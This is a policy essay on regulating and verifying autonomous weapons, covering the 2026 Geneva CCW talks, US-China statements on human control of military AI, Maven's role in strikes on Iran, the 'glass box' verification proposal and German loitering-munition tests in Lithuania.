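In 2020 the German government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. The armed forces' new AI concept has a different emphasis and distinguishes human control from human interaction, according to *Autonome Waffen*, Eckert's (2026) investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV. The defence ministry told CORRECTIV that the decision to use force stays with people, and gave two examples of what a weapon might then do by itself. Once a person has cleared them to fire, a ship's defences could fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats. A weapon could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions so that isolated soldiers can be rescued.

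Sauer's approach easily accommodates the ship. Suppressive fire is more troubling, because people are in those positions and civilians may be close by. The ministry would not say which steps of an attack a person must carry out. Eckert also reports that Germany argued in Geneva that permanent direct human control is unnecessary. This comes close to what Alwardt and Schörnig feared, that the phrase would remain in use but exclude less and less.

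Germany does now support binding rules, though it wants them to leave more room for the weapons. In 2021 Alwardt and Schörnig listed it among the states that wanted only a political declaration. In October 2026 it was one of 50 states that called for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Sauer, writing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, thought a UN agreement that included the key powers was more than unlikely. He criticised Germany for still having no binding official strategy of its own.

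### Geneva in November 2026

The CCW talks produced eleven principles in 2019, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Critics found them vague and redundant. According to UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls*, the UN and the Red Cross asked states in 2023 to negotiate a binding instrument by 2026. The expert group's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026, so much depended on the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November.

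Stop Killer Robots announced broad support for binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That count is not directly comparable with the 2021 count of 30, which covered states that wanted a ban, because a binding instrument can stop well short of a ban. The 98 states were a clear majority of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

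In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, to show that states disputed them, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. ABC News reports the outcome as two more years of discussion with no commitment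 to binding rules.

The result supports the claim that humanitarian arguments do not move the leading powers. Russia and the United States had heard them for more than a decade and still resisted the majority. Bot Mutiny adds that Washington would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. But the conference does not show that arguments from security would have worked better. Russia was fighting a war in Ukraine in which drones matter a great deal, and a government in that position is unlikely to give up a weapon for later stability.

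States that want rules can also avoid the veto by pursuing them outside the CCW, as earlier coalitions did with landmines, and Løvold expects them to do so. Alwardt and Schörnig had also suggested a new forum, but because they found the CCW's focus on lethal autonomy too narrow. The best argument depends on which treaty one wants. Humanitarian arguments suit a treaty among willing states, because most of those states already accept them. Alwardt and Schörnig wanted the leading powers to join, so they were right to look for a different argument.

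### An understanding between Washington and Beijing

On 20 November, as the Geneva conference ran into overtime, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the agreement more narrowly, as covering major strikes, and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America did not find Bessent's version in any written statement from the talks.

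The two governments had already taken more concrete steps in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

These are the most encouraging events of 2026 for Alwardt and Schörnig. The United States resisted binding rules in a humanitarian forum but was willing to work with its main rival on preventing accidents and misunderstandings, a classic aim of arms control. The November understanding fits their argument less well because it concerns human involvement, and they had expected armed forces to resist giving people time to decide. But "involved" is a weak word, since it covers even an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it.

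### Maven in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made the worth of a human decision a practical question. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A single team handling the targets one after another would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Several teams can work at once and planners prepare many targets in advance, so this figure doesn't measure the time spent on each target, but it indicates how little time such a pace leaves to question one. Eckert writes that in recent American strikes on Iran and Israeli strikes on Gaza, people were sometimes involved only in the order to attack.

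One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

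A person orders the attack when Maven is used, so it is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could fail to cover it. This strongly supports the view that much of the danger comes from systems that fall short of lethal autonomy. The pace of the strikes also fits Alwardt and Schörnig's warning about analysis that commanders have no time to check.

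The war is weaker evidence for their claim about stability. Outdated intelligence can mislead officers who use no AI, and the deaths in Minab are the kind of harm that humanitarian law exists to prevent, so campaigners can cite them without mentioning arms races. The United States was also fighting a much weaker opponent. US planners may conclude from the war that speed is an advantage, which would make them harder to persuade that an arms race in automation is against their interest.

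## What to regulate, and how to check it

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can recognise and count, such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles. In his 2021 chapter for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Alwardt argues that this method fails for many unmanned weapons. A drone's ability to lift a heavy load used to suggest that its owner meant to arm it, but civilian drones now carry heavy loads too, for research or freight. Bomb racks, targeting systems and attack software would identify a drone as a weapon, but the owner can remove them before an inspection and put them back afterwards. Some designs are clearly weapons, such as the X-47B, an American stealth drone prototype, but inspectors might not recognise others as weapons until somebody used them.

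Alwardt responded with a series of proposals, which he himself called "more or less realistic".

### Extending old treaties and rating new weapons

His least ambitious proposal is to apply existing treaties to unmanned tanks and aircraft. Most of these treaties do not specify whether a weapon needs a crew, so in theory they already cover unmanned ones. Alwardt wanted states to make this explicit. He also wanted them to include unmanned weapons from the start in a successor to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which had limited the numbers and locations of heavy weapons, and in any follow-up to New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons.

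This would work wherever the machine looks like a weapon, but few treaties remain to extend. Alwardt already considered the CFE treaty defunct, and New START expired in February 2026. Uppsala University (2026) describes a "Great Expiry" of agreements with independent inspection, 17 of which date from the 1990s, and finds that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight.

A bolder idea is to limit a state's total military potential instead of its number of tanks or aircraft. Assessors would rate each unmanned system on its general performance, the weapons it can carry, special features such as stealth or armour, and its degree of automation. They could open the machine and examine its parts, but Alwardt thought states were unlikely to allow this. They could instead inspect it from outside and ask the owner to demonstrate what it can do. Alwardt saw a very high potential for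 deception here, because the owner could hide some of the machine's abilities and a demonstration cannot prove that a weapon lacks an ability. Assessors would also have to check many machines one by one, and there is no agreed way to combine such different qualities into a single figure, a problem MARA already had.

### Components, exports and early bans

If a class of weapons cannot work without a particular part, states could control that part. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their export rules, already does this with lists of components for missiles and drones. Alwardt suggested going further and tracking the worldwide trade in important dual-use parts. A single shipment would mean little, but if one buyer collected a critical combination, other states could take this as a sign of a weapons programme and stop supplying that buyer.

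States would first have to agree on which combinations are critical. Alwardt also warned that export controls lose legitimacy if they don't apply equally to everyone, and that existing controls were eroding because governments wanted the sales. Software is another gap, because anyone can copy it across a border without a shipment to track. According to The Future Society, a policy organisation, even buyers of finished weapons often cannot check the software functions that shape targeting, and existing transfer controls do not require independent checks of those functions.

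Preventive bans would avoid some of these problems, since a weapon is easier to stop before armies depend on it. The ban on blinding lasers is the usual example. But Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed past attempts to restrict weapons and concluded that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to give it up. By that measure, autonomous weapons are much harder to ban than blinding lasers. Alwardt proposes early technology assessment, so that governments recognise the dangers in time and see a ban as a gain for everyone. This is sensible, but governments would have to act when they know least about what they would be giving up.

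### Full control instead of a veto

Alwardt's most original proposal is that states program weapons to protect human life by default, so that they may not select targets or kill people by themselves. To kill, a person would have to take full control, assess the situation, choose the aim and start the attack. In many schemes for human control, the machine picks a target and the operator can only stop it, so an attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted. Alwardt's rule would prevent the attack in that case.

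He took the idea from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and admitted that it would remain science fiction for now, because nobody knew how to make such programming permanent and verifiable. Another difficulty is that people sit inside tanks and buildings, so a weapon that may not kill people must either recognise when a target is occupied or leave nearly every military target alone. Taking full control also requires a working radio link, and the threat of jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces automate.

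Part of the idea is practical, though, if the rule applies to the control station instead of the weapon's judgement, because an inspector can examine a control panel much more easily than test whether a machine respects life. Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton, and Jürgen Altmann, the Dortmund physicist who had written the parliamentary study with Alwardt, had already suggested something similar in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They proposed that a treaty could require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select an ambiguous target and another to start the attack.

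### Slower decisions and a list of permitted uses

In their 2021 article, Alwardt and Schörnig also proposed that states could agree on speed limits for certain military actions and rule out acting on untested, purely computer-made analysis. They would slow war down first and let human control follow, whereas supporters of meaningful human control generally assume that such control will slow war down. Their model is taking nuclear weapons off alert, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles, so that leaders have time to think while the weapons are reassembled. A speed limit would keep its effect even if drugs or implants one day let soldiers think faster, unlike a rule that only required a human decision.

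The nuclear comparison is weak on the most important point, verification. Others may notice a warhead being put back on a missile, but a programmer can delete a pause from a weapon's software without leaving a visible sign. Alwardt and Schörnig also claim too much when they write that slowing down can guarantee meaningful human control. An officer with ten minutes to decide but only the machine's information can do little except approve its recommendation. A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles cannot wait, so the limit would also need exceptions where speed is most valuable.

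Their second proposal is a list of situations in which states may use autonomous weapons, such as perimeter defence on a clearly defined battlefield or air combat against other uncrewed aircraft. They would strictly forbid using these weapons in cities and other fast-changing surroundings, in situations where their use could destabilise a crisis, and for the targeted killing of people. Alwardt's chapter proposes similar worldwide rules of engagement that limit where a weapon operates, for what kind of operation, and with which capabilities. Such rules avoid the dual-use problem because they apply to how people use a machine, whatever its other uses. They also fit his method of judging deployments by four factors.

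Many uses are on neither list, such as an attack on a column of trucks on a country road. "Perimeter defence" is also ambiguous. It could mean shooting down rockets or firing at anyone who approaches a fence. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt only defences against threats such as missiles and shells, where people are in danger and have no time to react, and would never let a machine decide to attack a person. The list would be safer if it used their wording.

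Limits on how weapons are used have a discouraging history. In the early 20th century states tried to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, but Scharre and Lamberth found that restraint broke down once states faced the practical difficulties in war. Simple rules such as "no gas" worked better. A ban on autonomous weapons in cities could fail as the bombing rules did, because armies fight in towns and the edge of a town is hard to define. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would be simpler, though its drafters would have to specify whether attacking a crewed tank counts as attacking people.

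### Why states will not open their software

States sometimes obey rules that nobody checks. Gubrud and Altmann give the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets as examples. But cheating on those bans brings little advantage, while a state that secretly kept autonomous weapons might win a battle with them. Even an honest government might cheat out of fear that others were.

Alwardt says that states want inspectors to treat their weapons as "black boxes" and do not allow a deep look inside, which would prevent the obvious check, reading the software. They have a good reason, because the openness that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses, as Scharre and Lamberth point out. An enemy who knew how a drone recognises a tank could learn how to disguise one. Inspection would be of limited use anyway, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), because the owner could upload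 a version with autonomous attack soon after the inspectors left.

Recent research mostly supports this pessimism. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Rules on computing in data centres can't be verified today either, but they expect that states could verify them after the same five years. Inspectors can monitor the specialised chips in data centres, whereas weapons move around and armed forces guard their secrets closely. Regulating how companies train targeting software in data centres probably wouldn't solve the problem, because training a program small enough for a drone may take too little computing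 to be noticed.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a related comparison with nuclear treaties, whose inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a more hopeful idea, that safeguards built into a drone's chips might let states prove to each other that the drone requires a person in the loop. This could help prevent accidents, but a state that wanted to cheat could try to replace the chip.

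### The glass box

Alwardt and Schörnig thought that earlier work on verification deserved more attention. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), which they cite, is a four-page overview from an international panel of experts and does not propose a verification system. Gubrud and Altmann do. They gave up on proving that a weapon cannot attack by itself and asked how a state could prove afterwards that a person had controlled a particular attack. With Altmann's later refinements, the method works like this:

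1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A program computes a "hash" of the record. This is a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
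3. A sealed recorder at the control station stores the hash and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is public.
4. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which has logged the time of firing. The command must come before the shot, and the code's arrival shows that the weapon was in contact with that station.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes regularly. Months later, when the records no longer matter militarily, they request some of them, either at random or because they suspect a violation. They compute each hash again, and if it matches the stored one, nobody has altered the record.

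Alwardt and Schörnig describe the box as recording operational details for inspectors to analyse. In Gubrud and Altmann's design, it holds only codes and times, which makes it more acceptable because anyone who stole the whole collection would learn nothing useful. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remote attacks.

The method could also help inspectors check Alwardt's other rules. For a speed limit, they could use the records to see how many seconds passed between a target's appearance on the screen and the order to attack. If the records included the weapon's position, inspectors could also check compliance with a ban on use in cities.

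But a matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after sealing it. The record could have been false from the start, since an operator might press a button for the camera while software made the real choice. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Inspectors would learn even less about whether the operator understood the situation. States might also hesitate to request inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no state had ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to request an inspection on suspicion.

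For Alwardt, the biggest limitation is that a glass box documents attacks only after they happen. His main concern is stability, and in a crisis a government wants to know what the other side's weapons will do next. A glass box could show that many past attacks were under human control, but the same weapons may also have an autonomous mode that their owner is saving for a major war. The method is therefore better suited to enforcing humanitarian law, where it matters who was responsible for a past attack, than to calming an arms race.

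### A hundred loitering munitions in Lithuania

The German army began its first tactical tests of loitering munitions on 22 November 2026, after Germany had decided to buy them only in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026). A German armoured brigade tested about 100 of them at Rūdninkai, south of Vilnius, according to Wiegold's *Bundeswehr testet taktischen Einsatz von Kamikaze-Drohnen an der NATO-Nordostflanke* (2026). They were Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2, and most carried plaster instead of explosives. The following application of Alwardt's rules to these tests is not his own.

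Reconnaissance drones supplied the target data, and AI reportedly helped to find targets and assign munitions to them (Monroy, *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, 2026). A person still supervises these steps, but the software carries out much of the work and the operator only confirms it (Wiegold, *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, 2026). So while the radio link holds, the munitions are not autonomous by the usual definition, and the list of permitted uses does not apply to them. Alwardt's rule on full control is stricter. Confirming a target is more than a veto, because nothing happens without it, but he also wants the person to analyse the situation.

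The rules are harder to apply when an enemy jams the link. If the operator has already confirmed a particular tank and the munition is only finishing its dive, a person has chosen the target, much as with an ordinary guided missile, and nothing on Alwardt's list is a reason to object. If the operator has instead sent the munition to an area to attack any vehicle that looks like an enemy tank, it is an autonomous weapon. The list would probably allow this directly in front of the brigade's own positions, as perimeter defence, and would forbid it in Vilnius. It is unclear whether the list would allow it on a road behind the enemy's lines. His rule on full control would require the munition to break off in all three places, because nobody could take control of it.

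Monroy writes that the HX-2 can reportedly recognise and attack targets after losing its connection, but that it is unclear how independently the munitions would act in combat. A legal opinion by the German parliament's research service shows that international humanitarian law offers no simple answer either. The opinion, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), was completed on 6 November for a member of parliament and concerns human control over autonomous weapons in general. It was published two days after the tests began and drew two opposite headlines. Wiegold wrote that "kamikaze drones" were not the problem, and Monroy that parliament's experts saw autonomous functions as incompatible with international law.

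Wiegold cites the opinion's conclusion that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves and that the law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in. Monroy reports this too, but stresses the researchers' view that machines cannot at present identify and select targets lawfully without human intervention. His headline is too broad, since the researchers object to particular uses and not to autonomy itself.

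The passage on lost links, which Wiegold quotes at length, largely reconciles the two. In their report, the researchers demand that a weapon without a link attack only a specific target that people have identified beforehand, not anything that fits a general profile. Its range and operating time would have to be extremely limited, and it would have to switch itself off or return when these run out. On this basis, Frank Sauer told Wiegold that the munitions raise no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. He is right about a munition that finishes an attack on a confirmed tank, but Monroy's concern is justified for one that searches for a new tank by itself.

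An inspector could check some of this. Loitering munitions are easier to count than many drones because they have no obvious civilian use, although the plaster warheads show how easily an owner can change the payload. The inspector could also ask for a demonstration and cut the link to see whether the munition dives, circles or crashes, but the result would be valid only until the next software update.

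A real attack would destroy the munition and its glass box, so Altmann suggests that such weapons send their data to the control station just before they strike, so that the station can store both codes. A munition that has lost its link cannot do this, so the method fails in the case that matters here. Inspectors could still demand a sealed record, made before the link broke, in which the operator confirms a specific target, and compare that target with the place of the explosion. To find attacks without such a record, they would have to account for every munition, including those that crashed. That might be possible for the hundred in Lithuania, but hardly for the 50,000 attack drones that Germany recently promised Ukraine.

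Alwardt recommends voluntary openness until better checks exist. Germany could publish what its munitions do when they lose contact, which would largely settle the disagreement between Wiegold's and Monroy's readings. Russia would also learn whether jamming stops the munitions.
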